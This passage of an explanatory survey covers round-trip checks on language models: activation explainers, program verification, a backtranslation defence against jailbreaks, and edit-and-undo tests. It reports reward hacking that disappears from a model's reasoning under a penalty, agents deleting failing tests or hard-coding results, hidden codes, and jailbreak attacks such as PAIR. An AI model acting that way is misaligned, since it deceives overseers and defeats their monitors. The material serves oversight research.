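The method transferred only partly to Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and tested whether explanations correctly reported which of them had recently appeared. RECAP raised the share of reported words that were correct from 6% to 44%. But the share of grounded words was still 33 percentage points higher than the share of true ones, down from 42 without RECAP. When a new linear probe reported as many of the words that had appeared as the verbalizer did, it was about 80% accurate, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer failed to report.

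Dingeto also replaced true words in explanations with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. These replacements lowered the score about 87% less than random false words did. Even so, a probe on the RECAP model ranked a true word above a false one 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model performed at chance.

RECAP protects only the facts that developers choose in advance. It gave no advantage for other words, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. A developer could use it to keep known topics readable, but it is much less useful for finding a goal that nobody expected. It also doesn't show that the model uses the facts that remain readable. In one test, altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

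### Does an explanation add anything to the input?

A true claim about the text may still reveal nothing about the model. Before NLAs existed, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They tested two methods for describing activations, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question without any activations.

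| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better than the text alone, so high scores on these questions don't show that a method extracts anything from the model beyond what is in the input text. In another experiment, the verbalizer contained information that the target model lacked, and its answers often came from its own information. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, which reduces this mismatch but makes it harder to tell which model's information an explanation reflects.

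In a 2026 test, researchers investigated how models reach answers to math problems without writing out their reasoning, which is information the text doesn't contain. They had three open models immediately answer about 900 competition problems, then used released NLAs to explain the last activation before each answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B on the 123 easiest problems.

| The explanation … | Correct answers (45) | Wrong answers (78) |
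|---|---|---|
| mentioned the model's answer | 84% | 47% |
| singled out that answer | 42% | 0% |
| at least hinted at a relevant method or calculation | 76% | 14% |
| contained a coherent chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

Llama 3.3 70B had similar results, and Qwen2.5-7B did much worse. Low scores don't necessarily mean the NLAs failed, since the models may have guessed or not yet settled on an answer at that layer.

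Even the hints in an explanation may be guesses based on the problem statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations from the problem statements, without seeing any activations. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less accurately than the real explanation, but the best of ten was equally accurate. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer got the reasoning from the activation.

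The reconstructions were also too imprecise to capture small differences. When the researchers varied only the price in a problem about cans of soup, all three NLAs reconstructed the activations less accurately than guessing the average activation every time would have, so the FVE on these problems was below zero. An NLA can have a high FVE on varied text, where the topic accounts for much of the variation, and still miss the number that determines an answer.

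Steering can correct an answer without showing that the explanation is true. In one case from the same test, Gemma had to find the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which neither $2^n+1$ nor $2^n-1$ is prime. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. After the researchers edited out this mistake and steered the model with the difference, Gemma answered 6. But across 65 problems, steering with the right edit corrected 11 answers, while steering with an edit from a random other problem corrected 10, so disturbing the activation may be enough to explain most of the corrections.

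Explanations can still do more than restate the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. With nearly all of the 32 wordings of the questions, the model was more accurate when given NLA explanations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. An NLA can therefore bring out information that the target doesn't report when asked, but the verbalizer may have drawn some of these conclusions itself.

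An NLA can also improve its reconstructions by copying from the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version given the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. The longest passages its explanations copied averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

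Claims about the model's reasoning would need separate evidence even if every claim about the text were correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction requires a description to identify a state, not to explain what the state does. In their hypothetical example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to find the activation from the words alone. Replacing the part about softening bad news with a false account, such as the model estimating the reader's social class, would then change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

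They contrast this with an experiment that tested an explanation by intervening in the model. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had not been a step in the reasoning, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

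Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the deletion test. They argue that a claim helps reconstruction more when its wording is closer to the right activation, and that true claims tend to be closest, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. The test deleted only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims about the model's reasoning.

Their argument shows why the score can't verify such claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are usually false. The steering experiment with odd and even numbers is some evidence that the reconstructed states affect behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment links the state to the model's choice, but point out that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

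### How far the proposed remedies go

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. They explained each of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Looking for recurring claims helps with invented details, which tend to change from one explanation to the next, but it helps less with consistent errors. If an NLA always wrote "market" for "forest", repetition would make the mistake look more reliable.

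Their other advice, to check findings by other methods, worked for the unexpected replies in Russian because the researchers could search the training data for the suspected cause. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest to do where they matter most, since nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, and a real hidden goal has no known correct answer to compare against. This is true of direct checks, but researchers can still test a claim about a hidden goal indirectly, because it usually implies that the model will behave differently under some condition. The Carmichael case shows that such a test needs a control.

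Other remedies change the training. In an ordinary NLA, the reconstructor produces a single activation from each explanation. Suppose, in one dimension, that one explanation fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the reward can't distinguish the explanations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this limited the growth of false claims during training while keeping the gains in useful information. But the reward still depends on recovering the activation, so Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies.

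In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and a separate, frozen model to answer questions about the reconstructed text. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best alternative. Readers can inspect the reconstructed text, which makes invented content easier to catch. But the second model answers from that text and its own knowledge, so the method remains open to Li and colleagues' criticism that such descriptions may reveal only the input.

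Longer training doesn't reliably make explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs and found that results on every test of usefulness improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, explanations became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help more with reconstruction. Explanations got no better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but they continued to get better at revealing secret words that models had learned to conceal.

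Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded factual accuracy directly. After 500 iterations of ordinary training, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9. It checked claims about the text against the text, and predictions about what came next against four sampled continuations. The added training made claims about the text substantially more accurate. It caused little loss on other tests, except that it reduced the ability to detect concepts that researchers had added to the activations. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

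Rewarding accuracy about the text is the most direct remedy for false details, but it does little to prevent false claims about the model's reasoning. The scoring instructions tell the judge to neither reward nor penalize claims about "the model's inner state" that it can't check, although an explanation made up mostly of such claims can still get a low score. The reward may even make these claims harder to assess. Without it, an NLA's accuracy about the text gives some reason to trust its other claims. When training rewards that accuracy, it becomes weaker evidence that the uncheckable claims are true.

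## Could round-trip checks help people oversee what language models write?

Round-trip checks can help people oversee language models, mainly by showing where content has gone missing or changed. A passing score is weaker evidence that a text is correct, and it is no evidence that a plan in the text is acceptable. Answers, summaries and programs are easier to check than explanations of activations, because a person can read both the input and the output and settle a disputed case. But people usually lack the time to do this, and few will compare a long contract with its summary line by line.

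### Programs that must agree with two descriptions

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter that accepts an AI-written program only if the code, an English description and a formal specification all agree. The specification lists conditions that must hold before and after the code runs. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the list must have at least one element, and the result must be in the list and no smaller than any other element.

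Clover compares each pair in both directions, which makes six checks. In one, a verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, tries to prove that the code meets the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 receives one of the three parts and reconstructs another. Two specifications match if Dafny can prove them equivalent, and two pieces of code match if they give the same results on five inputs. GPT-4 judges whether two English descriptions describe the same behaviour.

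Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 correct textbook programs and four faulty versions of each. In one run, it accepted 45 of the correct programs and none of the 240 faulty ones. When each check had ten attempts and needed only one success, Clover accepted 52 correct programs and still no faulty ones. The researchers chose faults that Dafny's proof can't detect, so the reconstructions account for every rejection.

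No single check caught every faulty program. In one group of 60, the researchers had weakened the specification and the description together, so the two still matched. With ten attempts, the best of the five reconstruction checks rejected 43 of these programs and the worst only 4, while Dafny's proof check rejected none. When comparing two English descriptions, GPT-4 often overlooked information that only one of them contained. Clover rejected all 60 only because a program has to pass every check.

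Zero acceptances among 60 programs is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 5%, and four faulty versions of one program are too similar to count as four separate tests. Clover's results on a set of programs written by other researchers are more encouraging, because nobody had planted the errors. Clover accepted 24 of the 33 programs within its scope, and all 24 were correct. Six of the nine it rejected had real faults, mostly contradictions between the description and the specification.

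Clover can't detect a mistake shared by the code, description and specification. If a programmer asks for the largest number but needs the one furthest from zero, all three can agree and still be wrong for the purpose. Clover also works only on short functions whose description determines a single right answer for every input. GPT-4's main problem was writing invalid Dafny syntax. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so a current version of Clover would probably accept more of the correct programs, but how often it would accept faulty ones would need a new test.

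### Inferring the request behind an answer

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request, often by disguising it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, looked for the request in the answer instead, because an attacker writes the prompt but doesn't write the answer. Their defence has four steps:

1. The target model answers the user's prompt.
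2. An inverse model receives only the answer and guesses the request behind it, choosing the most harmful possibility if several fit.
3. The target model receives the guessed request as a new prompt.
4. If the target model refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

In one case, the target model wrote a plan in response to a prompt to play a criminal mastermind planning the heist of the century. The inverse model inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from that plan, and the target model refused the inferred request. This check uses the inferred request to test whether the model should have answered the original prompt at all, whereas most round trips score how closely the two match.

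The table shows how often an attack called PAIR failed, as a percentage of 50 harmful requests. PAIR uses another language model to revise the prompt based on the target's responses. In the last column, PAIR could test its prompts against the defended system.

| Target model | No defence | Defence, unknown to the attacker | Defence, attacker can test against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36% | 88% | 76% |
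| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 94% | 56% |

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because any response that GPT-4 rated below 10 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 10 counted as a failed attack. Newer models have also replaced all three targets, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The defence still requires the target model to refuse the request when it is stated plainly, and the inverse model to read the answer, which it may be unable to do if the attacker asks for the answer in cipher.

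The defence sometimes refuses harmless requests because the inverse model guesses the original request wrongly. To limit this, Wang and colleagues calculated how probable the original answer would be given the guessed request, and ignored the guess if that probability was too low. Vicuna's answers to 80 ordinary questions averaged 6.80 out of 10 for quality without the defence, 6.34 with it, and 6.11 with the defence but without this filter.

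An inverse model can rarely recover a prompt's exact wording. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best existing method recovered the exact prompt from the answer in only 4.3% of cases. Many prompts can lead to the same answer, so a check that required the original wording would reject almost everything. Wang and colleagues' defence needs only the request's general aim, which is much easier to recover.

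### Making an edit and undoing it

The most recent of these tests applies to office work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models real documents from 52 fields and pairs of opposite instructions. One instruction might be to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, and its opposite to merge the files back in date order. The model carries out each instruction in a fresh session, so it can't remember the original. If it makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original.

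The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in all. The table shows how much of the document remained intact, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
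| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. One round trip was not enough to rank the models, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started level and ended 16 points apart. Results also varied by field. Seventeen of the 19 models kept Python code almost intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for editing files and running code, although the researchers used only a basic set-up. Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test in April 2026, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

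A round trip saves people from writing reference answers, but here somebody still had to write a comparison program for each of the 52 fields. The program for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. General measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in these purpose-built scores.

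The score is also informative only if the model attempts each edit. A model that returned the ledger unsplit would have nothing to merge and would score perfectly, like the translator that copies its source text. Laban and colleagues checked that the models weren't taking such shortcuts. Even when a model attempts both edits, the score misses errors that the return edit cancels. If a model converts a ledger into euros at the wrong exchange rate and converts it back at the same rate, every original figure returns, but the euro figures are wrong.

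### Two illustrative calculations

Both of the following examples use invented numbers. In the first, a model summarizes a 40-clause contract but reverses one clause, making the customer liable for lost data instead of the supplier. An inverse model rebuilds the clauses from the summary, and 39 of the 40 match the originals, for a score of 97.5%. A company that accepts any summary scoring above 95% would accept this one, even though the reversed clause may be the one that matters most. A summary that garbled only the clause on how to address letters would get the same score.

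The check found the error, but the average hid it. With a list of the clauses that failed to match, a lawyer could read one clause instead of 40. The company could also weight the clauses by importance, but it would have to choose the weights before knowing which clause a model will get wrong.

If the summary also included an invented clause letting the customer cancel without notice, the same 39 original clauses would still match and the score would stay at 97.5%. Checking that every rebuilt clause has a source in the original would expose the invention, but only if the inverse model includes it in the reconstruction. Dingeto describes the same problem in natural language autoencoders.

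As a second example, suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 10% are wrong. The inverse model shares the misreading in 60% of the wrong ones, so those summaries pass. It also makes other mistakes, which cause 5% of the correct summaries to fail.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 accepted summaries, 60 are wrong, or 6.6%. The check has reduced the error rate by only about a third. In general, if $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong outputs that pass and $f$ the share of correct outputs that fail, then

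$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{e\,s}{e\,s + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

The result depends heavily on $s$. If the inverse model shared only 20% of the misreadings, 2.3% of accepted summaries would be wrong, compared with 10% if it shared 95%, which is the same as with no check. A team therefore can't tell from the pass rate how much a check helps, and has to ask people to judge a sample of the accepted outputs.

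### What a reviewer gains and what can still get through

The best argument for round-trip checks is that they direct scarce human attention. A reviewer who reads the 85 rejected summaries finds 40 errors, while reading 85 summaries at random would turn up eight or nine. The check needs no labelled answers, and the extra model calls cost far less than a person's time. When a summary fails, the check often shows the reviewer a specific difference, such as a missing clause or a changed quantity. If the check is used only to choose what to read, a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading, and a missed error leaves the reviewer no worse off than before, unless the reviewer has stopped looking at outputs that pass.

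That last condition is the main danger, because several kinds of bad output pass the check, including shared misreadings, invented additions and hidden codes. Hidden codes are unlikely, though, between models that have never trained together.

This kind of check also can't detect a bad plan that the model reports faithfully. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will make a failing test pass by deleting the test, and then does so. An inverse model could predict the action perfectly from the written plan, because the plan is accurate and complete, but the action is still unacceptable. Catching it requires judging the plan itself, as Wang and colleagues' defence does when it checks whether the target model would agree to the recovered request.

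Written reasoning raises a further problem because it can support an answer without having produced it. If a model copies an answer from a leaked answer key and then writes a textbook derivation, an inverse model can still recover the answer from the derivation. The check would show that the derivation leads to the answer, but not how the model got the answer.

### Measuring and training

A check that works on finished outputs can stop working when a model trains on its score. In the second example, $s$ was 60% for a model that had never trained against the check. Training would reward the model as much for replacing a misreading with one that the inverse model shares as for correcting it. If training raised $s$ to 95% and left the overall error rate at 10%, the pass rate would rise from 91.5% to 95%, but 10% of accepted summaries would be wrong, the same as without the check.

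The jailbreak results show a small version of this effect. Giving PAIR access to the defended system cut the defense's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 56%, even though PAIR made at most three rounds of attempts in 20 parallel conversations. A training run can make many thousands of attempts, and it updates the model after each batch.

Google has measured how another kind of training pressure affects written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* (scoring well by an unintended shortcut) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became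 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. It also had no inverse model. A round-trip reward encourages a model to include whatever information the inverse model has to recover, while a penalty on certain words encourages it to leave information out of its reasoning.

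The effect of a round-trip reward therefore depends on what the inverse model has to recover. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the inverse model has to recover that request from the model's reasoning. The request is harder to recover if the model writes "I'll hard-code the expected results" than if it writes an ordinary debugging plan, so the reward would discourage the admission, much as Google's penalty did. If the inverse model had to recover the model's action instead, the reward would favour the admission. But it would still not discourage hard-coding, and with enough training the model might report it in a form that only the inverse model understands.

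Developers have a practical reason to keep such rewards away from reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it monitored, as when GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning. This advantage may be shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models have better control over what their reasoning reveals and increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Checks on written reasoning cannot recover steps that a model does not write down.

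Using a round-trip check only for measurement doesn't entirely remove the pressure toward high scores. If a company tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best round-trip score, it has selected for that score, though far more weakly than a training run would. A developer who rewrites the training data each time the score drops also pushes the model somewhat toward higher scores. Developers can better judge whether a gain is real by checking it with a second inverse model that they don't use to make these choices.

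### Matching safeguards to failures

Each safeguard addresses some failures and leaves others untouched, so the choice depends on which failure would do the most harm.

| Failure | Safeguard | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides one serious change | Show a person every item that failed to return | Serious changes that the comparison treats as a match |
| The inverse model shares the misreading | Use a held-out inverse model, or an exact check where one exists; have people audit accepted outputs | Errors common to all the models, and rare errors outside the audited sample |
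| The output contains a hidden code | Paraphrase the output before the return trip; swap in an inverse model that never trained with the generator | Codes that survive both changes |
| The output adds false claims | Check every claim against the source; flip claims one at a time to see which ones affect the reconstruction | Claims that no source can settle; flips show what the score depends on, not what is true |
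| The model copies the input or skips the edit | Check the intermediate output separately | Errors that this check doesn't cover |
| The output faithfully describes a bad plan | Have a person or a separate model judge the plan | Harms that the judge doesn't recognize |
| The reasoning leaves out what the model did | Compare the reasoning with records of the model's actions | Causes that leave no trace in either |
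| Training exploits the check | Keep the score out of training, or audit regularly with a check that training doesn't use | Slow selection through repeated testing |

For a contract summary, the first four rows matter most. A company could paraphrase the summary, have a model from another developer rebuild the clauses, compare them with the originals in both directions, and send every mismatch to a lawyer. For a coding agent, tests and records of its actions are more useful because they show what the agent did, even if it didn't report it.

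These safeguards can also create work. If paraphrasing made 15% of the correct summaries fail instead of 5% and caught no extra errors, reviewers would have to read 175 rejected summaries instead of 85, and only 23% of the 175 would be wrong. Auditing accepted outputs also takes time, but it shows how many of them are wrong, which the round trip can't. With the rates in the second example, a person who read 100 randomly chosen accepted summaries would find six or seven wrong ones on average.
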